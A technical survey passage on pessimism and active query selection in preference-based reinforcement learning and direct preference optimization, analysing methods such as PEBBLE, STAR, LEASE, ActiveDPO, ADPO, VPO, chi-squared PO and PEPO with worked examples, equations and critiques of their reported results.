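| Best-of-$n$ sampling | The $n$ candidates for each prompt | The ranking score, or $n$ itself | Every reward model runs on every candidate, even after deployment |
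| Off-policy actor-critic | Clips in the stored experience | Reward, value function, discount, policy constraint | New rewards for all stored experience after each update, and any extra value functions |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Recorded clips only | The same four | Value functions to retrain in each round if the queries depend on them |

Policy-gradient methods sample responses, score them, and make the better ones more probable. They usually train a value function too, but mainly as a baseline to subtract from each score. A baseline $b$ that is the same for every action does not change the expected update, because

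$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\,b=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=0.$$

Lowering the baseline therefore adds little caution, so the penalty has to apply to the reward or to the distance from the reference policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) combines the two in theory by keeping the KL penalty and replacing the estimated reward with a conservative one.

Best-of-$n$ sampling does not train a policy, so only the ranking of the candidates matters. With 64 candidates and five reward models, every reply requires 320 reward evaluations, but an improved reward model takes effect immediately.

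In algorithms that learn from stored experience, the value function decides which actions the policy prefers. Pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ whenever it calculates the value of action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-\Gamma(s,a).$$

The penalty grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, but penalties on individual steps add up faster than the uncertainty of the clip's total reward. Suppose a clip has 50 steps and the estimated reward of each has a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting one standard error per step lowers the clip's total by 5. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is only $0.1\times\sqrt{50}=0.71$, so the system has subtracted about seven standard errors from the total.

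### PEBBLE and stored experience

Much of the work on robots builds on *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which made learning from comparisons work with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps past experience in a replay memory and trains on it repeatedly. PEBBLE's loop has four steps.

1. Before anyone gives feedback, the robot explores. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, which gives annotators more varied clips to compare.
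2. At regular intervals, the system selects pairs of clips, an annotator compares them, and the system refits the reward model.
3. The system recalculates the reward of every step in the replay memory with the new reward model.
4. The robot gathers more experience and trains on random batches from the memory, until the next round of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which train on fresh experience and then discard it. These work better when the reward changes but need far more interaction with the environment. SAC needs less interaction, but without the third step its memory would hold rewards from many versions of the reward model.

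In a test with a four-legged robot, relabelling the memory significantly improved performance. In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with up to 2,100 labels, fell short of the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward.

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards, but not the value estimates that the system learned from the old ones. SAC trains its value function $Q$ by minimizing

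$$\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\bar V(s')\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar V$ comes from a slowly updated copy of $Q$. After relabelling, $r$ is new but $\bar V$ still reflects the old rewards.

Suppose the old reward model gave 1 point per step for standing still. With $\gamma=0.99$, standing still forever is worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$. New labels then reduce the reward to 0. The first training target after relabelling is $0+0.99\times100=99$, although the correct value is 0. Each complete round of updates removes 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 rounds.

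The slow copy adds to the delay. In one published set of settings for SAC, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current estimates every second update. The error would then take nearly 28,000 updates to halve, while the system may collect new labels every 5,000 steps. This is an extreme case, because the robot never leaves the state. The error fades faster if the robot soon moves on to states with accurate values.

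The delay affects both query selection and conservatism. A rule that selects queries by disagreement about values may use outdated values. If new labels remove an uncertainty penalty, the stored rewards rise at once, but the value function still includes the old penalty, so the policy may keep avoiding behaviour that annotators have just approved. Retraining the value function from scratch after every update would prevent this, but it would take much more computation than relabelling. Relabelling a full memory of one million steps with three small reward models takes three million evaluations.

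### How STAR adds caution

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds two precautions to this loop, both intended to work with other preference-based methods too.

The first is the label smoothing described earlier. With an assumed error rate of $\varepsilon$, it caps the fitted reward gap between two clips at $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is about 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2.9 for STAR's setting of 0.05. The cap applies to the total over a 50-step clip, so STAR's setting allows an average gap of about 0.06 per step. Without smoothing, training would keep widening the total gap toward 100, the limit when each step's reward is kept between −1 and 1.

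Smoothing is a weak form of conservatism because it does not depend on the number of labels. In the three-answer example, $\varepsilon=0.05$ lowers A's estimated reward from 0.99 to 0.88 and B's from 1.10 to 0.97. B still has the higher estimate, although only four labels support it.

STAR's second addition targets overestimated values. An ordinary value function learns from the value of the action that the policy would take next. If the memory contains no such action, its value is an extrapolation and may be far too high. STAR therefore trains a second value function, $Q_\xi$, which uses only next actions found in the memory. The soft maximum that fits Bai and colleagues' description gives the target

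$$\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\tau\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\text{stored}}\Big[e^{Q_\xi(s',a')/\tau}\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. A high temperature gives the average value of the stored actions and a low one gives the highest. If three stored actions are worth 10, 8 and 2, a temperature of 6 gives 7.5. A fourth action with a mistaken value of 30 has no effect if the robot never tried it.

In continuous tasks, the robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so most states are stored with only one action. The soft maximum then equals that action's value, and $Q_\xi$ comes close to estimating how well the robot's past behaviour would do.

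Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a value function restricted to stored actions never exceeds the ordinary optimal value function, and equals it once the memory contains every action in every state. But both value functions use the learned reward, so the restriction doesn't correct the error if the reward model overrates a stored action.

Finally, STAR pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q_\xi(s,a)}$ with a KL penalty of weight $\eta$. Writing out the divergence shows what this does:

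$$-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\eta\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q_\xi(s,a)\big]+\eta\,\mathrm{entropy}(\pi)-\eta\log Z(s).$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so apart from a bonus for randomness, the policy maximizes $Q+\eta\,Q_\xi$. STAR sets $\eta=0.1$, which gives the cautious value function a tenth the weight of the ordinary one. The policy's own action may be missing from the memory, in which case $Q_\xi$ also has to extrapolate. The printed objective adds the divergence to a quantity the policy maximizes, which would push the policy away from the reference. Bai and colleagues must have meant to subtract it.

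### What the STAR experiments test

The online experiments covered three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 labels per task and five runs each. A score of 1 means a method did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The comparison includes two later methods. SURF adds labels predicted by the reward model, and MRN adjusts the reward model to improve the value function.

| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm | Average |
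|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

STAR's average is 35% higher than MRN's, the best alternative. But a score of 1 does not mean that the robot mastered a task. In the ablation study, the full method opened the window in only 65% of attempts.

| Version | Running (return) | Opening a window (success) | Sweeping (success) |
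|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |
| Label smoothing only | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Cautious value function only | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Both | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |

Each addition helped on its own in all three tasks, and the cautious value function helped more than the other addition. In running and sweeping, using both together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

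All the online methods selected queries by ensemble disagreement, so the comparison tests the effect of conservative reward estimation but not of query selection. Developers could combine STAR with another selection rule, such as SENIOR's, but the paper does not test this.

The annotator in these experiments was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. None of the labels were wrong, so smoothing must have helped by limiting overfitting to a small dataset, not by correcting for mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with fewer labels benefit from a larger $\varepsilon$, which fits this explanation because a true error rate would not depend on the number of labels.

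They also report that STAR overestimated values by 7% in the running task, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF. These figures are hard to interpret because they compare values based on the learned reward with returns under the true reward. Preference comparisons from an annotator who never errs do not determine the scale of the learned reward, and smoothing shrinks it. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from smaller rewards rather than better value estimates.

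The offline experiments used real human labels, between 100 and 1,000 per task. DTR, the strongest alternative on the first two groups of tasks, balances seeking high learned rewards against staying close to successful recordings. IPL learns values from preferences without a separate reward model.

| Tasks | STAR | DTR | IPL | Implicit Q-learning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.7 | 55.9 | 16.7 | 58.8 |
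| Locomotion | 91.5 | 88.7 | 79.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 77.0 | 74.3 | 79.3 | 78.6 |

The paper claims a 29.7% improvement over the state of the art in offline settings, but STAR leads DTR by only about 3 points and trails IPL on the robot-arm tasks. STAR's maze scores have standard deviations of 10 to 17 points. On locomotion, STAR with a few hundred human labels beats an established algorithm given the true reward, which suggests that these scores depend on much besides the quality of the learned reward.

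### Generated comparisons in LEASE

Developers working with offline data can't collect new clips from the robot, but they can simulate some. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to generate pairs of clips. An ensemble of three reward models, trained on 100 real labels, then predicts which clip people would prefer. LEASE keeps a pair only if the ensemble's average confidence is high and its members agree.

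For most locomotion tasks, the average probability must exceed 0.85 and the standard deviation must stay below 0.05. Model predictions of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 meet both thresholds, but predictions of 0.74, 0.97 and 0.99, which have the same average, vary too much.

Active learning uses the same measure in the opposite way, sending the pairs with high disagreement to people, and the two uses are compatible. But the generated labels contain no new information from people, and the filter misses any error that all three models share. LEASE also turns a predicted probability of 0.88 into a definite preference, which widens the fitted reward gap, whereas STAR's smoothing limits that gap.

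LEASE then retrains the reward model once on the real and generated pairs, and trains the policy with one of two standard offline algorithms, conservative Q-learning (CQL) or implicit Q-learning (IQL). CQL lowers the values of actions missing from the recordings, while IQL avoids evaluating them. The next table compares LEASE with the same algorithms trained on 100 and on 2,000 real labels. People labelled the locomotion pairs, and the labels for the simulated hand came from the true reward.

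| Tasks and learner | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| Hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| Hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

With CQL on locomotion, generated pairs seem to replace 1,900 human labels. However, about two thirds of the improvement in score comes from a single dataset, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18 over three runs. With IQL, most of the gap on locomotion remained.

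The filter mattered, because without it the generated pairs left the CQL average on locomotion at 59.4, the same as with no generated pairs, and lowered the IQL average from 65.2 to 63.7. Checking agreement as well as confidence raised the accuracy of predicted labels by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points in three hand tasks.

The filter does not check whether the simulated clips are realistic. When Liu and colleagues trained the environment model less thoroughly, the score on a hand task fell from 132.5 to 87.7. LEASE also does not lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest doing so in future work, but the offline algorithms that LEASE relies on are already pessimistic.

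### Counting caution twice

Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 5 and an unusual one has an estimated value of 8. The reward model's standard error is 0.5 for the familiar action and 2 for the unusual one. The learner separately subtracts 2 from the unusual action's value because the recordings contain few examples of it.

| Action | Estimate | Reward penalty only | Learner's penalty only | Both penalties |
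|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Unusual | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The system still prefers the unusual action with either penalty alone, but rejects it with both. If both penalties measure the same uncertainty, the system has subtracted two standard errors where its developers intended one. This happens, for example, if each value function in an ensemble learns from a different reward model and the system penalizes disagreement in both ensembles.

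Two penalties can be justified when they cover separate risks. An action's reward is uncertain when there are few labels, and its consequences are uncertain when there are few recordings. But subtracting both penalties in full is too much for a one-standard-error bound. Two independent standard errors of 2 combine to $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}=2.8$, which would leave the unusual action at 5.2 and still ahead. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defends two layers of caution against separate risks, since the data are limited and the environment may change after training.

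Many actor-critic methods already include some caution because they train two value functions and use the lower estimate, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. *A Tutorial* (2025) classes it as pessimistic and notes that it is widely used in online reinforcement learning. If the two estimates have independent normal errors, the lower one is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the truth. STAR's base algorithm already used this technique, and more caution about values still helped. Both value functions learn from the same reward model, so taking the lower estimate does not protect against errors in the reward.

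Offline learners can be so conservative that the reward hardly affects the policy they learn. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, some on the true rewards and others on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true ones. On some datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards did well and occasionally beat those trained on the true reward.

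The explanation involves both the algorithm and the recordings. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that lead outside the data. In tasks such as hopping, the recording stops when the robot falls, so a learner that stays within the data stays upright and can hop well without any information about the goal. In half-cheetah, a running task in which every recording has the same length, learning from wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the recordings. The reward also mattered more when the data were diverse, because the learner had more ways to stay within them.

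*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) likewise found many standard tasks where a zero or constant reward worked about as well as the true reward. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), made this comparison with four common offline algorithms, including CQL.

These findings weaken the evidence from offline benchmarks for STAR and LEASE. With CQL, reducing LEASE's real labels from 100 to 20 lowered its average locomotion score only from 64.4 to 63.6. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could work with even fewer labels, but the tasks may simply need little reward information. The amount needed probably varies by dataset, since Li and colleagues found that CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking tasks.

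Too little caution is also common. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) found several cases in which training with a KL penalty raised performance on the learned reward while true performance fell. Under its own method, which restricts the policy to actions that the dataset supports, the two followed the same trend. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) describes constraining behaviour alone as a less efficient form of pessimism than more advanced techniques.

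Developers can check for both problems by adding one form of caution at a time to the same learner and including a run with a reward of zero, as Li and colleagues recommend. If the zero-reward run scores as well as the others, developers cannot tell from that task whether the labels or the reward penalty helped. Shin and colleagues propose tasks that avoid this problem, such as learning to circle a maze from recordings of only short trips between random points. In their experiments, selecting recorded clips by ensemble disagreement worked better than the other selection methods they tried.

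Pessimism makes some labels unnecessary, as the three-answer example showed. For instance, a learner that never leaves the recorded behaviour doesn't need labels for simulated clips that no policy limited to that behaviour could produce.

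## Use with direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so developers cannot measure such a model's uncertainty or lower its scores. The nearest substitute is the policy's implicit reward, which developers can calculate for any response by running the policy and the reference policy on it.

The implicit reward is a single estimate with no measure of confidence. In the three-answer example, DPO gives B an implicit reward of 1.10 relative to C whether B wins 3 of 4 comparisons or 3,000 of 4,000.

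The DPO loss also doesn't limit how often the policy gives responses outside the data. Suppose the policy could give another answer, F, that appears in no comparison. A policy that gives A, B and C 40%, 45% and 15% of the time has the same loss as one that gives them 0.40%, 0.45% and 0.15% of the time and F the other 99% of the time, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each labelled pair. A separate reward model's estimate of F's value is also a guess, but developers can inspect and lower it before they train a policy on it.

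### Measuring uncertainty with gradients

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, choose queries by the gradient of the implicit reward instead of its value. Let $g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's weights. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the difference in implicit reward between two responses by about

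$$\big(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)\big)^\top\delta.$$

For small changes, then, the gradient plays the same part as the feature vector in a linear reward. With $z=g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)$, ActiveDPO selects the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z},\qquad V=\sum_{\text{selected pairs}}z_iz_i^\top.$$

This score is the same as APO's, except that it uses gradients instead of fixed features. Like APO's, it omits the factor $p(1-p)$ for label noise. The implicit reward is zero at the start of training but the gradients are not, so the score can be used from the first batch. It also accounts for uncertainty in earlier layers as well as the last.

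The theoretical support is that the error in any estimated reward difference is at most a constant times the score, plus a small remainder. This bound holds for very wide, fully connected networks trained with an extra regularization term. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two results it relies on has no general proof for transformers, the networks that language models use.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so the method calculates gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are 1% to 2% of the size of the full model. It then projects these gradients at random onto 8,192 dimensions, which roughly preserves their inner products. The method selects pairs in batches of 50 and updates $V$ after each one. This update needs no label and discourages near-duplicates within a batch. Covering all 8,192 directions would take at least 164 batches. Until then, some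 directions have no labels, and the score mostly favours pairs unlike any selected before.

The last shortcut scales every gradient to length 1, which departs from the score in the theorem. Lin and colleagues give contradictory reasons for it. They write in one passage that longer responses have smaller gradients, so the unscaled score favours short responses, and in another that the reverse is true. Scaling improved results on long-form question answering but made little difference on Reddit summaries.

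The experiments trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on these two tasks. In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each method chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Policies trained on ActiveDPO's choices generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs, although the methods ended with similar rewards on one task. Active preference learning, which Oh and colleagues found no better than random selection in online DPO, did well with Gemma-2B but worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B.

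This result suggests that a poor measure of uncertainty was probably an important reason why selection failed in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. They also used no separate reward model, but neither does ActiveDPO. In the ActiveDPO experiments, however, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the policies, and it scored them on only 100 prompts. The comparison with APO is also uneven, because APO kept its original responses while the other methods generated new ones in each round.

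Lin and colleagues argue that the right queries depend on the model being trained. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different halves of a dataset and then trained each version on three sets of preferences. One of the three sets gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. ActiveDPO takes the model into account, but it requires a forward and a backward pass through the model for every candidate.

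### Asking only when the policy is unsure

Another approach goes through the pairs in order and asks an annotator only when the policy can't already predict the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) begins by analysing this idea for linear rewards. Its algorithm requests a label only if $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$ exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$, where $z$ is again a difference in features.

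By the determinant lemma, each such label multiplies $\det V$ by more than $1+\Gamma^2$. The determinant can't grow that fast for long when the features are bounded, so the number of queries is at most about $d/\Gamma^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Suppose also that every response is either the best for its prompt or worse than the best by at least $\Delta$. If $\Gamma$ is small enough, the error on any pair the algorithm skips is below $\Delta$, so it has already chosen a best response. The number of queries is then of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, apart from logarithms, however long the algorithm runs. Setting the threshold requires knowing $\Delta$.

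The version for language models, Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), replaces this measure of uncertainty with the absolute difference in implicit reward. If this difference is at most a threshold $\gamma$, ADPO queries a label. Otherwise, it trains on the label that the policy predicts.

A large estimated difference in reward can be based on only a few labels. With $\gamma=1$ in the three-answer example, ADPO would query a 101st comparison of A with C, whose estimated difference is 0.99. It would not query B and C, whose estimated difference is 1.10, and would instead count another win for B based on four labels.

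The policy's own labels can also reinforce its errors. Let $m$ be the difference in implicit reward in favour of the response that the policy prefers. If annotators prefer that response with probability $p$, the average push that a label gives to $m$ is

$$p\,\sigma(-m)-(1-p)\,\sigma(m)=p-\sigma(m).$$

This is negative whenever the policy is too confident, so human labels pull $m$ back towards the true log-odds. When the policy supplies the label, the push is $1-\sigma(m)$, which is always positive, so a mistaken preference grows stronger and similar pairs become less likely to reach an annotator.

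The revised version, Ji, He and Gu (2025), compares these labels with the dataset's. By step 950 of training on UltraFeedback, the policy had labelled 43,904 pairs, and 76% of its labels matched the dataset. The threshold was 1.3, so the policy's predicted probability of being right was at least 79% for each of these pairs. The policy was therefore somewhat overconfident, though some of the mismatches may be errors in the dataset.

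| Training of Zephyr-7B | Labels | TruthfulQA | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 40.4 | 59.8 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 45.2 | 62.8 |
| ADPO without its own labels | 34,000 | 45.3 | 62.9 |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 52.3 | 65.9 |

ADPO had the best average while using about a quarter of the labels. More than three quarters of its lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Most of the benefit depended on the policy's own labels. ADPO scored slightly below DPO on two tests of chat quality with this model.

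The 2024 version reports three benchmarks that the 2025 version leaves out, and ADPO did worse than DPO on all three. With the lowest threshold and 16,000 labels, ADPO's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 27.9% before any preference training to 20.4%, while DPO reached 29.7%. With a higher threshold and 32,000 labels, ADPO's accuracy was 28.5%. We would expect this if the policy's own labels reinforced its errors, although Ji and colleagues suggest unstable training as the cause.

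Part of the saving in labels comes from the dataset being larger than DPO needs. In the 2024 experiments, DPO averaged 58.60 over the six benchmarks after 35,700 labels and 58.66 after all 62,000, while ADPO averaged 59.01. Even without a selection rule, DPO therefore needed only about 58% of the labels to score almost as well as it did with all of them.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

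Developers can also choose which prompts to label. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) score a prompt by how much its responses differ in quality. They sample several responses, predict the probability $\hat p$ that each would be preferred to each of the others, and calculate the variance of these probabilities. The variance is zero if both responses in every pair are equally likely to win, and 0.25 if every pair has a certain winner.

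They claim that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, when the variance is calculated from the implicit reward. That can't be right for ordinary labels, because every implicit reward is zero at the start of training. The variance would then be zero for every prompt, so every gradient would be zero and DPO would never begin to learn.

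A similar bound does hold at the start of training if we use people's true preferences $p^*$. The average gradient for a prompt is then

$$-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(p^*-\tfrac12\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its length is at most $\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p^*)}$ times the typical size of the difference in gradients. A prompt whose responses are all about equally good can teach the policy little. The bound doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high variance will teach it much.

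Guo and colleagues estimate the variance with an external reward model, so the method needs a model that already predicts preferences reasonably well. The variance measures how much the responses differ rather than uncertainty about that difference, so the method favours clear comparisons, which a method for learning a reward model might skip as uninformative.

The prompts in each of two datasets were split by variance, and models were trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. Llama-3.1-8B had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval of 36.2% when trained on the top half of UltraFeedback and 34.9% when trained on a random half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, the rates were 36.2% and 33.6%. For Mistral-7B, training on the top half instead of a random half raised the win rate by 0.2 points with UltraFeedback and 3.4 points with Chatbot Arena. The same reward model was used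 to choose the prompts and label the pairs.

Another experiment used the labels that come with UltraFeedback. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. The difference is too small to show that less data is better, but a tenth of the labels did at least as well. Without a run on a random 10%, it is unclear how much of this result is due to choosing high-variance prompts.

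Choosing prompts with high variance also worked better than choosing those with the largest gap between two responses' rewards, in all six combinations of dataset and reward model. On Anthropic's data, the lead in win rate shrank from 2.0 points with the largest reward model to 1.0 with the smallest, so Guo and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the lead grows when the reward model is small.

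### How a worst-case reward becomes a supervised loss

The methods so far choose labels but do not make DPO conservative. In 2024, Liu, Lu and others found that a pessimistic objective leads to a simple addition to the DPO loss. Start with a policy that must do well under the worst reward function that still fits the labels:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\eta\,\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

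Here $\pi_b$ is a baseline policy, $\mathcal L(r)$ is the prediction loss on the labels, and $\eta$ is its weight. PET has the same form but uses best-of-$n$ sampling instead of the KL penalty.

Suppose that we can exchange the maximum and the minimum, which requires conditions such as a convex set of reward functions. For a fixed reward, the best policy $\pi_r$ satisfies $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and the maximum of $\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\beta\log Z$. Subtracting the baseline's reward gives

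$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The reference policy is fixed, so what remains is to minimize

$$\eta\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, developers only need to add a term that raises the probability of each preferred response.

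In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives all the answers equally often, $\beta=1$, and the supervised loss on each preferred response has a tenth of the weight of the preference loss. Adding the supervised term lowers B's implicit reward from 1.10 to −0.34 and raises A's slightly to 1.04. B was preferred only three times, and with only four comparisons, the preference loss increases little when B's reward falls. The supervised term also rules out the policy that gives F 99% of the time, since that policy would make the preferred responses very unlikely.

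The result depends on the baseline. Answers that annotators rarely saw are also rare among the preferred responses, so imitating those responses makes the policy cautious about such answers. If the supervised term keeps the same weight relative to the average preference loss, this caution does not weaken as labels accumulate.

### One term with two signs

The same derivation also gives an exploration bonus. Define the value of a reward function as the most that any policy could gain over the baseline under it:

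$$V(r)=\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r].$$

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, developed for both settings, adds the value to the usual fit with one sign or the other. With $\alpha$ as its weight, the two objectives are

$$\text{online: }\min_r\ \mathcal L(r)-\alpha V(r),\qquad\text{offline: }\min_r\ \mathcal L(r)+\alpha V(r).$$

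Online, the system favours rewards under which some policy would be very good, and the labels it then collects can confirm or refute them. Offline, no further labels will arrive, so it favours rewards under which no policy beats the baseline by much. Substituting the implicit reward turns these into losses for the policy, apart from a constant:

$$\text{online: }\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[\log\pi],\qquad\text{offline: }\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[\log\pi].$$

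The offline loss is the DPO loss plus a supervised term, and the online loss pushes the policy away from the baseline's responses. In the three-answer example, the baseline always gives C, the reference policy is uniform, $\beta=1$, and the value term has half the weight of a single label.

| Objective | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Share of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.98 | 0.85 | 44%, 39%, 17% |
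| Plain DPO | 0.99 | 1.10 | 40%, 45%, 15% |
| Online | 1.00 | 1.51 | 33%, 55%, 12% |

The value term changes B's estimate far more than A's, whether it raises or lowers them, because fewer labels constrain B's. Neither version needs an ensemble or an explicit measure of uncertainty.

Mei and colleagues prove guarantees for both the online and offline settings at the same rates as in standard reinforcement learning, but each version has a weakness. Li and Yan constructed their example of persistently uninformative comparisons for the online version. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the offline guarantee still depends on how well the data cover every policy, whereas the argument for pessimism requires coverage of only one good policy.

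### Chi-squared regularization

Another method from 2024, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi^2$PO) by Huang and others, changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose that the labelled responses come from the reference policy, and measure how well they cover a policy $\pi$ by

$$C_\pi=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

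Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward on the reference policy's responses, once both rewards have the same zero point. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimate of the policy's value is off by at most

$$\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac\beta2C_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Subtracting $\tfrac\beta2C_\pi$ from the estimated value therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. This penalty is the chi-squared divergence, up to scale and a constant. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a bound, because KL divergence can be small even when coverage is very poor.

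$\chi^2$PO uses both penalties. Writing $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big(u+\log u\big)+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

That last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as it does in DPO, so the only change to the DPO loss is replacing $\log u$ with $u+\log u$. This makes the policy much less sensitive to large rewards. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another has a reward higher by $10\beta$. DPO's formula makes the second response about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while this formula makes it only about 9 times as likely.

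In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives the answers as often as they appear in the labelled pairs: A 48% of the time, B 2% and C 50%. With $\beta=0.02$ and the KL penalty alone, the resulting policy gives B 88% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 11%. But if the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, B ranks above A even with the chi-squared penalty, because the penalty doesn't account for B having only four labels.

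### An ensemble of DPO policies

The assumption that labelled responses come from the reference policy, or from another known policy, is often false. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many language models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities developers can't calculate. Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), the method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), doesn't require knowing which policy produced the responses.

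PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one DPO policy $\pi_\ell$ on each, as a LoRA adapter on a shared model. It then takes the lowest implicit reward that any member gives to a response. Putting this minimum into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\min_\ell\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)=\min_\ell\pi_\ell(y),$$

up to normalization. The reference policy cancels, so the final policy gives each response in proportion to the lowest probability that any member gives it. The full method also corrects each member's zero point, which this formula leaves out.

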